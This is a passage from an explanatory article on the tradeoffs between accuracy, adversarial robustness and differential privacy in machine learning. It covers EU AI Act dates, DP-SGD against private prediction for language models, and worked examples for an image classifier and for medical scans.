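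The article names these attacks but does not require adversarial training or differential privacy, and it sets no minimum for clean or robust accuracy. A provider could comply by using other measures that suit the risk. But the article does make it harder to ignore either accuracy or robustness, since a provider cannot defend a system by making it too inaccurate for its purpose, or keep it accurate by leaving it open to an obvious attack.

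As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers will need to check the text in force to know which dates apply.

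### Does DP-SGD protect against the wrong attacker?

The privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the model's weights after every update. Most companies show outsiders much less. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) argue in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* that a language model behind an online interface reveals only its outputs, so a developer who uses DP-SGD gives up accuracy to protect against an attacker that deployment does not face.

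A survey of 271 practitioners supports the premise. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, found that 75.5% gave third parties no access to the model's weights, while 7.7% made them public. Membership inference is possible without the weights, however, and 37.3% let third parties submit inputs and see the outputs, which is all it usually needs. (About a quarter of participants skipped at least one of the questions about access, so these shares are somewhat uncertain.)

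The alternative is private prediction, which adds noise to the model's answers instead of its training. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's version works roughly as follows.

1. Choose 128 overlapping subsets of the private text so that each record is in exactly half of them.
2. Fine-tune a small add-on to a public model on each subset, and secretly pick one subset as the real one.
3. For each new token, let all 128 versions vote.
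4. If they agree, release the token without noise, because it reveals nothing about which subset is real. If they disagree, add noise to the real version's vote in proportion to the disagreement.

With GPT-2-small, this kept 74% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. Each token may reveal at most b units of information about the secret choice, so T tokens reveal at most bT. A standard inequality then limits the success of a membership attack to

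0.5 + √(bT/2)

With b set to 2⁻³², about 0.00000000023, the limit after a million tokens is 51.08%, hardly better than guessing. By the same formula, it rises to 61% after a hundred million tokens and 84% after a billion. A popular service could produce that many in a short time. The measured leakage was about 17% of what the formula assumes, so the true risk grows more slowly, but a developer who wants a proof has to use the formula. By contrast, a model trained with DP-SGD can answer any number of questions without further loss of privacy.

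The guarantee is also narrower than DP's, because it covers a random choice among the 128 subsets rather than every possible dataset. In one test, an attacker could learn almost nothing about whether a planted sentence was in the real subset, yet the model still produced the sentence. The method also requires 128 votes for every token.

Defenders of DP-SGD can reply that weights do not always stay secret, since someone may steal them or the company may later publish the model or put it on customers' phones. A developer who trained without DP cannot then add the guarantee to copies already in circulation. Attacks on outputs also improve. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani themselves point out that newer membership attacks, which adjust for how difficult each record is, make weakly defended models look much worse than earlier tests suggested. A correct privacy proof remains valid as attacks improve,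 whereas a model that passes today's test may fail a later one.

A differential privacy proof holds forever, but this is a convincing reason to use it only when ε is small. At ε = 8, the proof guarantees so little that the practical case for the model still depends on testing it with real attacks. How long the data stay sensitive also matters. Hiding the weights and limiting queries may be enough for a model that a company replaces every month and trains on data that will soon be public. Secrecy is harder to rely on for a model trained on medical records, because they stay sensitive for a lifetime.

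Adversarial training has a milder form of the same mismatch. Developers measure robust accuracy mostly with attacks that use the weights, but only 4.1% of participants in the 2023 survey gave third parties both the weights and a way to submit inputs. Evasion was possible without the weights in 34.6% of cases. The survey compared 11 evasion attacks that don't use the weights, and nine of them needed at least 100 queries, so limiting queries could block many of these attacks without reducing accuracy. A limit would not stop an attacker who designs adversarial examples on a similar model and submits only the finished ones.

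### A team with 50,000 labelled images

Suppose a team wants to train a classifier on 50,000 labelled photographs of everyday objects. Its data resemble CIFAR-10, so the published results for that dataset give a rough idea of its options. The results come from different networks and attacks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Training | Additional images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ρ = 8 |
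|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 96.0% | About 0% |
| Adversarial | None | About 85% | About 55% |
| Adversarial | 300 million generated | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| DP, ε = 8 | None | 81.4% | – |
| DP, ε = 1 | None | 56.4% | – |
| DP, ε = 8 | ImageNet pretraining | 96.7% | – |
| DP, ε = 1 | ImageNet pretraining | 94.7% | – |
| Both, ε = 8 | ImageNet pretraining | 91.7% | 57.8% |
| Both, ε = 2 | ImageNet pretraining | 90.5% | 53.6% |

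The team should first identify who might attack the classifier and how. If the classifier sorts the team's own product photographs, nobody outside can alter the inputs and the training set holds no secrets, so ordinary training is the right choice. If it screens pictures uploaded by strangers, some of whom want to get a banned item through, evasion is a real threat. If the photographs come from customers' homes, the customers' privacy is at risk.

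Next, the team has to decide whether it needs a provable guarantee. For evasion, that would require a method such as randomized smoothing, which greatly reduces accuracy. For privacy, a team that has promised its customers a formal guarantee, or plans to publish the model's weights, has good reason to use DP. It must also account for how many photographs each customer contributed. If each contributed five, a guarantee of ε = 1 per photograph weakens to ε = 5 per customer.

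The accuracy of both methods then depends on what other images are available. If the team only needs to defend against evasion, it can train a generator on its own photographs. If it only needs privacy, it can pretrain on ImageNet, which contains similar objects, and lose very little accuracy even at ε = 1. If it needs both, pretraining is easier, because a generator trained on the team's photographs would also need DP. The robust accuracies in the last two rows still need to be checked with stronger attacks.

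That leaves the question of how much accuracy the team can spare. Bunzel compares a loss of two percentage points to an insurance premium and warns that ten may make a model unusable. Whether the premium is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and assume that the ordinary classifier gets all of those wrong. Adversarial training with generated images makes fewer mistakes overall once

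75.3q > (96.0 − 93.6)(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 3%. Without generated images, the threshold is about 17%. Few services face that many attacks, but a successful attack can do much more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it is 100 times as harmful, adversarial training with generated images is worthwhile when more than about one input in 3,100 is an attack.

Computation may determine which method a small team chooses. The best adversarially trained network took hundreds of times as much computation as an ordinary one, though a smaller network trained on a million generated images still reaches about 63% robust accuracy. Private training of a final layer on top of a public network takes much less computation. A team that can give up almost no clean accuracy could also combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Bunzel found that one such hybrid lost the least clean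 accuracy of all 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 at this radius, keeping about 95.2%.

### The same choice with medical scans

If the 50,000 images are scans of patients, privacy becomes the main concern, and the unit of privacy should be the patient rather than the scan, since one patient may have many scans. Evasion matters more if outsiders submit the scans, for instance to support insurance claims, than if the scans go straight from the hospital's machines to the model.

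ImageNet is now a much less reliable substitute for private data. In one comparison, pretraining on medical images cut the loss of AUC at ε ≈ 1 from about 14 points to 6, so the team should look for medical images that it may lawfully use this way. DP will not protect the patients in those images. Settings tuned for CIFAR-10 may not work on scans either.

Teams working with medical scans should also reconsider the usual attack radius. A change of eight brightness levels that leaves a picture of a horse recognisable might hide a faint tumour, and adversarial training would then teach the network to ignore the detail it is supposed to find. A radiologist should check the altered scans before the team trains on them.

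An average loss of six points may hide a much larger one for rare diseases. The team should measure accuracy on these diseases separately and compare it with that of doctors working without the model. If the private model misses too many cases, the most promising remedy is to pool scans with other hospitals, because noise reduces accuracy less at the same ε when there are more patients. If that is impossible, the hospital could train without DP, keep the weights on its own computers, let only its doctors query the model, and regularly test whether the model reveals whose scans it was trained on. It would then have to tell patients that their privacy depends on the hospital's security and has no mathematical guarantee.
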